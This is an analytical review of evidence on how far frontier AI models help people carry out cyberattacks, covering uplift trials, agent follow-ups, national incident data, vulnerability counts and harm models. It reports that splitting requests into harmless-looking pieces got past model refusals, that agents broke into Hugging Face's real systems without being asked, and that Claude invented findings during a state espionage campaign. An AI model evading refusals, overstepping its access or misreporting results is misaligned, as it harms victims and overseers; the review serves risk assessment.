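AISI asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical skills, attempted practice attacks that involved network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's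 Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

RAND arranged the tasks in three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

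Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, they would make the AI group slower on average, while similar novices without AI would have given up and not been counted. The real speedup for novices could then be larger than 2.2 times.

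AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them. Of these, 40% (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with working safeguards, and may underestimate how much AI helps someone who has removed them.

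### What the trial could have detected

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. With 78 people in each group, a success rate near 50% and the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference the trial could find that reliably is about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 78) ≈ 0.22

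or 22 percentage points. The square root is the typical random error in the difference between the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

Comparisons within a skill group are weaker. If half of the participants were novices and half were technical, as assumed in the table, each group had about 39 people with AI and 39 without.

| Comparison | Smallest difference found reliably | Difference on the easiest chain |
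|---|---|---|
| Novices with and without AI | 32 points | 18 points |
| Technical participants with and without AI | 32 points | 5 points |
| Novices' uplift against technical participants' uplift | 45 points | 13 points |

Under these assumptions, if AI raised novices' success by 18 points, a trial of this size would fail to detect it almost two-thirds of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +40 points, so the data would be reasonably compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The trial was even less able to show that novices gained more than technical people. An 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would require about 1,900 participants.

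These figures change if success was much rarer or more common than 50%. Success was very rare on the harder chains, so the trial measures the success rate there quite precisely. For example, if none of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true success rate would probably be below 4%. The trial is much less informative about smaller gains, because someone who got halfway through a hard chain with AI's help still counts as a failure.

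"No significant uplift" is therefore not the same as "no uplift". Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of an effect, but never evidence that there is none. Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. If an uplift of 10 percentage points would matter, RAND's trial couldn't have passed such a test. Even if its two groups had succeeded equally often, at rates near 50%, the 90% confidence interval used in the test would have extended 13 points on either side of zero.

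Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making false alarms rarer by using a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, rather than the usual 5%. With RAND's numbers, either change would raise the smallest reliably detectable difference from 22 points to about 29, and a trial would need about 260 participants to bring it back to 22. If a trial can't recruit more people, the stricter significance level makes it more likely to miss a real danger, which is a serious drawback when a developer is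 waiting for the result before releasing a model.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

Measuring how far each person gets can reveal smaller gains. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang term for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Each of 38 novices tried some of eight simple attack tasks, making 101 attempts in total. On some attempts they had code written by models from mid-2025, and on others they had only the internet.

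With the code, novices got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which combined the results task by task, a novice with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this result wasn't significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to the small number of tasks.

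Che and colleagues' results are consistent with RAND's finding that AI helped novices most at the start, since someone can get one step further and still fail to complete an attack. But the studies differed on refusals. When Che and colleagues divided tasks into small, harmless-looking requests, the ten models they tested rarely refused, even though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately. RAND's participants may have met more refusals because of how they asked.

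The weaker performers gained most. Among participants who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. But chance could account for part of this gain if the researchers ranked participants by their results without the code, because people who do badly once often do better the next time.

### How much experts gain

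Success rates can understate how much AI helps experts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Yet Hack The Box found that elite teams with AI worked three to four times faster. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32.

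The teams chose whether to use AI, so some of these differences may reflect which teams chose it. The choice also affects risk, because a tool doesn't help people who don't use it. At a later Hack The Box event, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, but teams that might have needed more help mostly did not.

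The evidence on the hardest work comes from developers' own accounts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on recently patched Windows flaws, the model produced its first proof of concept within 31 minutes, and its slowest complete exploit took 5.7 hours.

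The cost saving may be modest. Each Windows exploit cost roughly $2,000, which would buy 33 hours of work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. If an expert would need two weeks, or 80 hours, to write one, the model cuts the cost from $4,800 to $2,000. Specialists in writing exploits probably charge more, which would increase the saving. The time saving is much larger, and it matters more when companies are rushing to install a patch. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any Windows device in a typical company's fleet received the update.

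All of this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide. The experts only estimated how long the work would have taken them, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The comparison also leaves out the flaws that the model failed to exploit. To measure properly how much the model helps experts, researchers would have to time similar experts working on the same flaws with and without it.

Experts may also be able to use a model on kinds of software where others can't. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models are strongest on software like the code they were trained on, such as popular browsers and open-source projects. They are probably weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the knowledge the model lacks and use its reasoning to search for flaws.

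Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI could expose smaller companies to more attacks by experts. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces expert attackers, mainly because experts have more valuable targets. If a model lets each expert attack many more companies, that protection weakens, even if the model can't do anything the expert couldn't. Irregular therefore criticises tests that count only attacks a model completes alone, because those tests don't measure progress on the steps that take experts longest.

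### When the model does most of the work

After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions containing no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people had up to eight hours and the help of a chatbot, and almost none completed the harder attacks.

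Both the models and the way people used them had changed, and RAND's comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them run commands themselves. A chatbot tells its user what to try, and the user then has to run the commands, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately. Claude Code does these steps itself. Some of the 2025 models might have done much better as agents than they did as advisers.

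The follow-up also included no novices. RAND's researchers gave the instructions, and they knew that each challenge had a solution. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, and that chatbots can help with the installation. That is plausible, and Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) described a similar real case in June 2026. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a working exploit. Those engineers were not typical novices, though, since they worked at an AI company and presumably knew how to direct a model.

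These results expose a problem with human uplift trials. A person working with a model may do worse than the model would alone, because the person asks the wrong questions or ignores good answers. In a biology study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models often outperformed the novices using them. If the same happens in hacking, a trial of people using chatbots can miss the risk from an attacker who lets the model work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding tests in which the AI works alone. Testing the 2025 models as agents would have shown whether the models or the participants limited RAND's results.

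Trials also take so long that their models are out of date by the time anyone reads the results. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. RAND published its trial about nine months after the newest models in it came out, and at AISI's rate that is enough time for the length to grow to

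2^(9 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.8

times what it was. Biology offers a similar warning. After a 2025 laboratory study found little benefit to novices, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) showed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better on the same problems.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how scores and uplift were related in earlier trials. This would be quicker than running a new trial, and could work while people keep using models in the same way. It would probably have failed to predict the results of RAND's second study from the first, because a relationship learned from people asking chatbots for advice may not hold once agents run the attack.

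### What still takes people

The main reply to the autonomy argument is that an attack involves more than the technical steps. Someone has to choose the victim, keep the intrusion hidden and turn stolen data into money. RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people or systems that can detect and respond to an attack. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone can't measure.

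Bowley raises a different objection in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a response to the first AISI range that Mythos Preview completed. Bowley calculates that a human expert would have done the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. The cost argument is now much weaker, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for AISI's harder range, which would pay a $60-an-hour professional for less than three hours.

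The less work attackers still have to do themselves, the more attacks they can carry out. Suppose a criminal gang spends 100 hours on each intrusion: 40 on getting in, 35 on moving through the network and taking data, and 25 on choosing victims, negotiating and collecting the money. If a model takes over the first 40 hours, the gang can carry out 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7, times as many attacks. If an agent takes over the next 35 as well, the gang can carry out four times as many. The remaining 25 hours of human work prevent any further increase, but a gang that can attack four times as often is already far more dangerous. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agent needs no supervision and that the gang can find enough victims.

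A novice with the same agent may earn nothing, because someone who can break in may still not know how to negotiate a ransom or launder the payment. An established gang that lacks only an exploit writer has the most to gain from a model that can write exploits. RAND grouped its participants by technical skill rather than criminal experience, so its trial can't show how much such a gang would benefit.

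Some attackers also aren't trying to make money, so the need to do so doesn't limit them. A vandal may only want to destroy data, and a government may want secrets or the ability to sabotage a power grid. Governments already employ people to choose targets and keep operations hidden, but they have a limited number of experts. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this shortage is one reason cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, and that AI agents will ease the shortage. If so, the greatest uplift could go to attackers who were already highly capable, and a trial of novices would not detect it.

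## Whether uplift shows in real attacks

Trials and benchmarks can only help predict what attackers will do with a model, but by late 2026 there was also some evidence of what they were already doing. Britain's NCSC had reported a rise in attacks that used AI, and the number of known software flaws had doubled in a year, though neither finding establishes how much AI helps attackers.

### From forecasts to a "marked rise"

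On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that advanced AI would probably raise cyber risk within months. The agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Three months later, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

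In a May 2025 assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense as a result. Its successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), appeared in the autumn and extends the forecast to 2028. It draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check all the evidence. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had already described one judgement about 2028 in a mid-year speech. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. On British intelligence analysts' scale, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%.

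The NCSC was more confident in its annual review, published on 3 November. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" (about an 80% to 90% chance) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency thinks it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then.

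The review's figures for the past year show little sign of such a change. In the 12 months to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases. It rated 80 as nationally significant, down from 204 in its 2025 review, though the drop may reflect a change in how the agency rates incidents. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or tricking people, as sceptics had predicted.

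Horne nonetheless warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He said AI let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at a once unimaginable scale, though it had not created new ways to attack (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). Officials treated the surge in newly discovered flaws as evidence that the change had begun. However, Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

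Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon, 2026), doesn't contradict the annual review's incident figures, because those figures stop at the end of August. It is harder to reconcile with the remark about exploitation, which Martin reported in November. The discrepancy may be partly because the agency was counting AI-assisted attacks rather than all attacks. If a gang uses AI for a break-in it would have carried out anyway, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises by one but the total stays the same.

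### More attacks with nothing new

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals built such frameworks for authorised tests of their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Artex was getting the most attention and that the NCSC named five others. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. The agency says the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale.

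*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the frameworks tried to find and exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold in the network from which people or agents could continue the attack.

Much in the notice supports the sceptics. The NCSC stressed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they had lacked before. The attacks did not require a model that can break into an up-to-date browser. The agency judged that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier.

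People who worry about uplift can point to the same notice, in which the NCSC wrote that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". Attackers did the same things as before, but more often, faster and at lower cost. Rodriguez and colleagues call this throughput uplift, and it raises expected harm even if each attack is less likely to succeed. In an invented example, a gang checks 500 companies a month by hand and gets into 2% of them, or ten companies. With agents, it checks 20,000 a month and gets into only 0.5%, or 100 companies, though it may not have time to extort them all.

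The autumn attacks are fairly good evidence that AI lets attackers cause more harm for the same effort, although the NCSC gave no figure for the size of the rise. They are weak evidence that it lets attackers do something they couldn't do before. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of help counts as meaningful.

Withholding a new hosted model wouldn't stop the attacks in the notice, because attackers are already using open models. But some attackers also get hosted models through illegal resellers, despite the developers' account checks. If they could buy a much stronger model this way, they could put it into the same frameworks and possibly start finding new flaws as well.

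### Counting exploited flaws

CVE is a catalogue of publicly recorded vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

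VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It had 1,363 entries for 2026, which gives

1,363 ÷ 100,222 ≈ 1.4%

VulnCheck describes this share as stable. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, the number that year was about

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670

and it had doubled by mid-November 2026. The figure of 670 is an estimate that depends on the share having been the same, so it can't be used to confirm that exploitation doubled.

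Other organisations have compared the two years more directly, with mixed results. Hinton (2026) reports figures from Cisco's research group Talos on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own count in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), and Greig (2026) reported it in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

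| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CVE.ICU | All recorded flaws | 48,150 in 2025, 97,664 by 14 November 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws | 1,363 by 13 November 2026, about double if the share was 1.4% in 2025 |
| Talos | Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws | Up 37% in a year, while all recorded flaws rose 105% |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 in all of 2025, 141 in the first eight months of 2026 |

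At the same pace, Google's count would reach about 212 by the end of 2026, 67% more than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the increase at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different periods. On CISA's list, the exploited share must have fallen by about a third (1.37 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.67). All of these counts rose, but it isn't clear that exploitation kept pace with discovery.

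The lists are also compiled differently. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines four lists including VulnCheck's, showed 674 exploited flaws after eight months of 2026. Ten weeks later, VulnCheck alone had twice as many. The autumn rise may explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, attackers would have had to exploit new flaws at more than three times the earlier rate, so most of the gap probably comes from different counting rules. Zero Day Clock dates each flaw by when a list first included it, which can be long after attackers began exploiting the flaw.

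Zero Day Clock also does not use the ratio of exploited flaws to recorded ones. The number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which doesn't affect exploitation. If many of the additional entries are minor flaws that nobody would have recorded in 2020, attackers could become much more active without raising the percentage. The 1.4% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a newly found flaw is, and its stability is weak evidence of whether AI is helping attackers.

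### Why officials saw no matching rise

The number of exploited flaws could increase a lot without officials seeing a matching rise in attacks. Each flaw gets one entry on a list of exploited flaws, whether a spy used it against a single ministry or criminals used it against 100,000 companies. If a handful of flaws still account for most attacks, as in the older data that Allodi and Etalle reviewed, several hundred more exploited flaws could have little effect on the number of victims.

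The delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation also matters. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck found that the median delay was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. With an 80-day median, half of the flaws published in October that attackers eventually exploit wouldn't be exploited until about January. The shorter delay is a sign that attackers are getting faster, although a surge in newly published flaws might lower the median even if they weren't, by giving them more new flaws to choose from.

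The counts still weigh against the sceptics' view. If attackers already have all the exploits they need, finding twice as many flaws should leave the number they exploit roughly unchanged and halve the share exploited. Even the smallest increase in the table, 37%, is more than that argument predicts. But none of these lists measures how often attackers use each flaw, so attackers might have added many rarely used exploits while a few still cause most of the damage, as sceptics expect.

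The sceptics' prediction about zero-days has held up better. Google attributes the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly using serious known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Before June, Microsoft patched an average of about 100 flaws a month. Talos counted 975 in the September release and 1,415 in October, but attackers had already exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. These figures cover only exploitation before the patches came out, so they don't rule out a wave of attacks afterwards. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found with AI, and quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

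Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches and adapt published exploit code than to search for zero-days, though they call this only a possibility. It would fit Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn patches into exploits within hours, but attackers could also be getting faster without a model that capable. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a public proof of concept existed began within 48 hours of its publication.

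The number of published exploits is weak evidence of uplift, because fake exploits and submissions without code don't help attackers. VulnCheck's staff reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, close to the roughly 20,000 they had collected in all of 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws, and that the most common reason VulnCheck rejects a GitHub submission is that it contains no exploit code.

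### What AI did in known attacks

Individual attacks can show what AI contributed, which national totals can't. The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploit code and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

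If those percentages referred to working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes overstated or invented findings, including passwords that didn't work, and people had to check its results.

Outside researchers quoted by Ars Technica doubted that the campaign was such a milestone. They noted that few intrusions succeeded and that the attackers relied on well-known tools, and they compared the AI to hacking toolkits that had automated parts of the work for years. Other critics complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same attack in their own networks. These are good reasons to doubt that Claude gave the group a new ability, but weaker reasons to doubt that it saved the group a lot of work. Anthropic was well placed to observe those savings because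 it had the records of what its model did.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 did far more measurable damage but is weaker evidence of uplift. Thieves took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the risk of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but it isn't evidence of whether a model that writes exploits would have helped the thieves.

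Artex was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission, also in October. Martin says the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the framework. If the warning is right, attackers with very different skills and budgets are using the same cheap software, though it may do little for skilled state hackers except save them time.

In another case, an AI research agent discovered a serious vulnerability in BeyondTrust software, but AI may have played no part in the attacks that followed. The vulnerability became public in February 2026. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. Some of the groups stole data. Google doesn't report whether any of the six used AI. Without the research agent, the flaw might have stayed unknown for years, or someone less scrupulous might have found it instead.

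### A break-in nobody asked for

Some of the clearest evidence that models can break into real systems comes from accidents. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's systems were in ordinary use, and no test designer had planted a route into them, so the incident counts against the objection that models succeed only in artificial environments.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, much as the attackers did in the autumn. The incidents don't establish that the models could defeat strong defences everywhere.

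These incidents also aren't examples of uplift, since no criminal used the models and any computing power came from the developers. To get the same result, an attacker would have needed a similar model, perhaps with its safeguards off. But if agents can break into a company without being asked, an attacker who deliberately directed them at one would probably get something useful.

### Why it is hard to attribute an attack to AI

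The developers could investigate these accidents because they had run the agents themselves. Victims of a crime may find the attacker's connections, commands and malware, but they don't have the conversation with the model, which took place on someone else's computer. An exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators can look for signs of AI use, such as unusual speed or exhaustive searching, but ordinary scripts can also be fast and exhaustive.

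Defenders are therefore most likely to recognise AI when attackers use a noisy, well-known framework such as Artex. They will tend to miss an expert who privately asks a model for one exploit and uses it carefully. The NCSC's notice may overemphasise low-effort attacks on old weaknesses, because the agency can recognise those.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks can also rise because defenders get better at recognising them. Suppose AI helps with 300 intrusions a month and defenders recognise 10% of these as AI-assisted, so they report 30. After several public warnings, they know what to look for and recognise 30%, so they report 90. Reports have tripled, although the number of AI-assisted intrusions has not changed. This could explain some of the "marked rise", but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the NCSC has its own incident handlers and intelligence.

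Developers can read what their users ask for and what the model does in response, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign, but they can't see what attackers do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on a private computer. Illegal resellers also hide the real customer behind someone else's account. The attacks in the NCSC's notice relied on open models and resellers, so developers would have had trouble spotting many of them. Even when a developer catches someone writing an exploit, it may never learn whether the exploit worked or whom it harmed.

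Matching a developer's records with a victim's could show what the model did in a particular attack, but not whether it provided uplift, which depends on what the attacker would have managed without the model. The low-skilled attacker who used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies probably couldn't have done so alone, but a state with its own exploit writers might have broken into the same organisations anyway, a few weeks later.

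## Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Records of real attacks rarely show how much a model contributed, and they only become available once attackers have the model. Some researchers therefore try to calculate the harm in advance by combining a model's test results with estimates of how attackers work and how much damage they do.

### What each step of an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the main danger of AI is that it could make the slow, expensive and highly skilled parts of an attack cheap. They proposed tracking what it costs to carry out a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

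Researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. For each type, they look for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources, and test how far a model could cut the time and skill those stages require.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. Weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the malicious code, took 36% on average, reconnaissance took 19%, and exploitation took only about 10%. If a model made both weaponization and exploitation free, attacks would cost 46% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.8 times as many. That is a large increase, but the other stages would still limit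 attackers.

The test results that accompanied the framework are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones, and often failed because it mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of the same idea. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). In 2026, Irregular found that Astra was much better at exploitation than at evasion, so the stages that AI makes easier can change within two years.

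Rodriguez and colleagues planned to combine such results into a "cost differential score" for each model. They published success rates and a chart of potential savings, but no figure for how much cheaper an attack would become. Even that figure wouldn't show how many more attacks would follow or what damage they would do.

### From a benchmark score to dollars

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the damage too, and in December 2025 published risk models for nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model uses their formula for expected harm, which multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.

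They first use incident reports, surveys and expert advice to estimate these four quantities for a world without useful AI. They then ask how each would change if attackers had full access to a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench.

To connect the scores to the formula, the researchers rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and measure a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve. They use BountyBench, which contains real vulnerabilities, to help estimate the chance of breaking in and the number of attackers. They use Cybench to help estimate the chance of moving between machines and the size of the ransom, though they concede that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

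No data connect these scores to real attacks, so experts have to estimate the connection. An expert might be told that a model can solve a particular BountyBench task and asked how many attempts a year a criminal gang would make with the model's help. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true number lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

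The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. A single scenario required 50 of these estimates from each specialist in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a range of possible yearly losses.

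### A ransomware scenario with and without AI

The human experts worked on a scenario about ransomware against small companies. Gangs of about ten people look for companies with a vulnerable application open to the internet, like the file-transfer server in the earlier example. They break in, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand money.

Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, an attempt succeeds with probability

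0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

These are the chances of breaking in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, reaching other machines, collecting the data, staying in contact with the compromised machines, getting the data out and encrypting the systems. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The researchers round the total to $0.8 million. With ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, the expected harm is

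10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, they scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover everyone they think carries out such attacks. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024.

The next table also shows the simulated experts' most likely values for attackers with AI. Its last row multiplies them in the same way as above.

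| | No AI | Leading models of October 2025 | A model that solves the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The models of October 2025 multiply the harm by about 2.5, mostly because more attempts succeed. If attackers already have those models, the stronger model adds $332 million in harm, the difference between the last two columns.

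The formula can also show what better exploits alone would do. If a model made breaking in and gaining higher privileges certain, the chance of success without any other help would rise from 6.4% to

0.064 ÷ (0.60 × 0.70) ≈ 0.152

and the harm would rise to about $243 million. Even perfect exploits at those two steps would multiply the harm by only 2.4, unless they also led to more attempts. They probably would, because the 60% chance of breaking in applies only to companies where the gang has already found a vulnerable application. A model that finds new flaws would give the gang more companies to attack.

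The range is far wider than the table suggests. In the full simulation for the October 2025 models, the middle 90% of results ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most likely result was $103 million, almost the same as the figure without AI, but this similarity doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the two figures aren't comparable. The figure without AI is a simple product, while a few very large results pull the simulation's average well above its most likely value.

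The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did. The two groups roughly agreed about the chances of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The $258 million estimate may therefore be too low, though nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

### Giving "meaningful" a number

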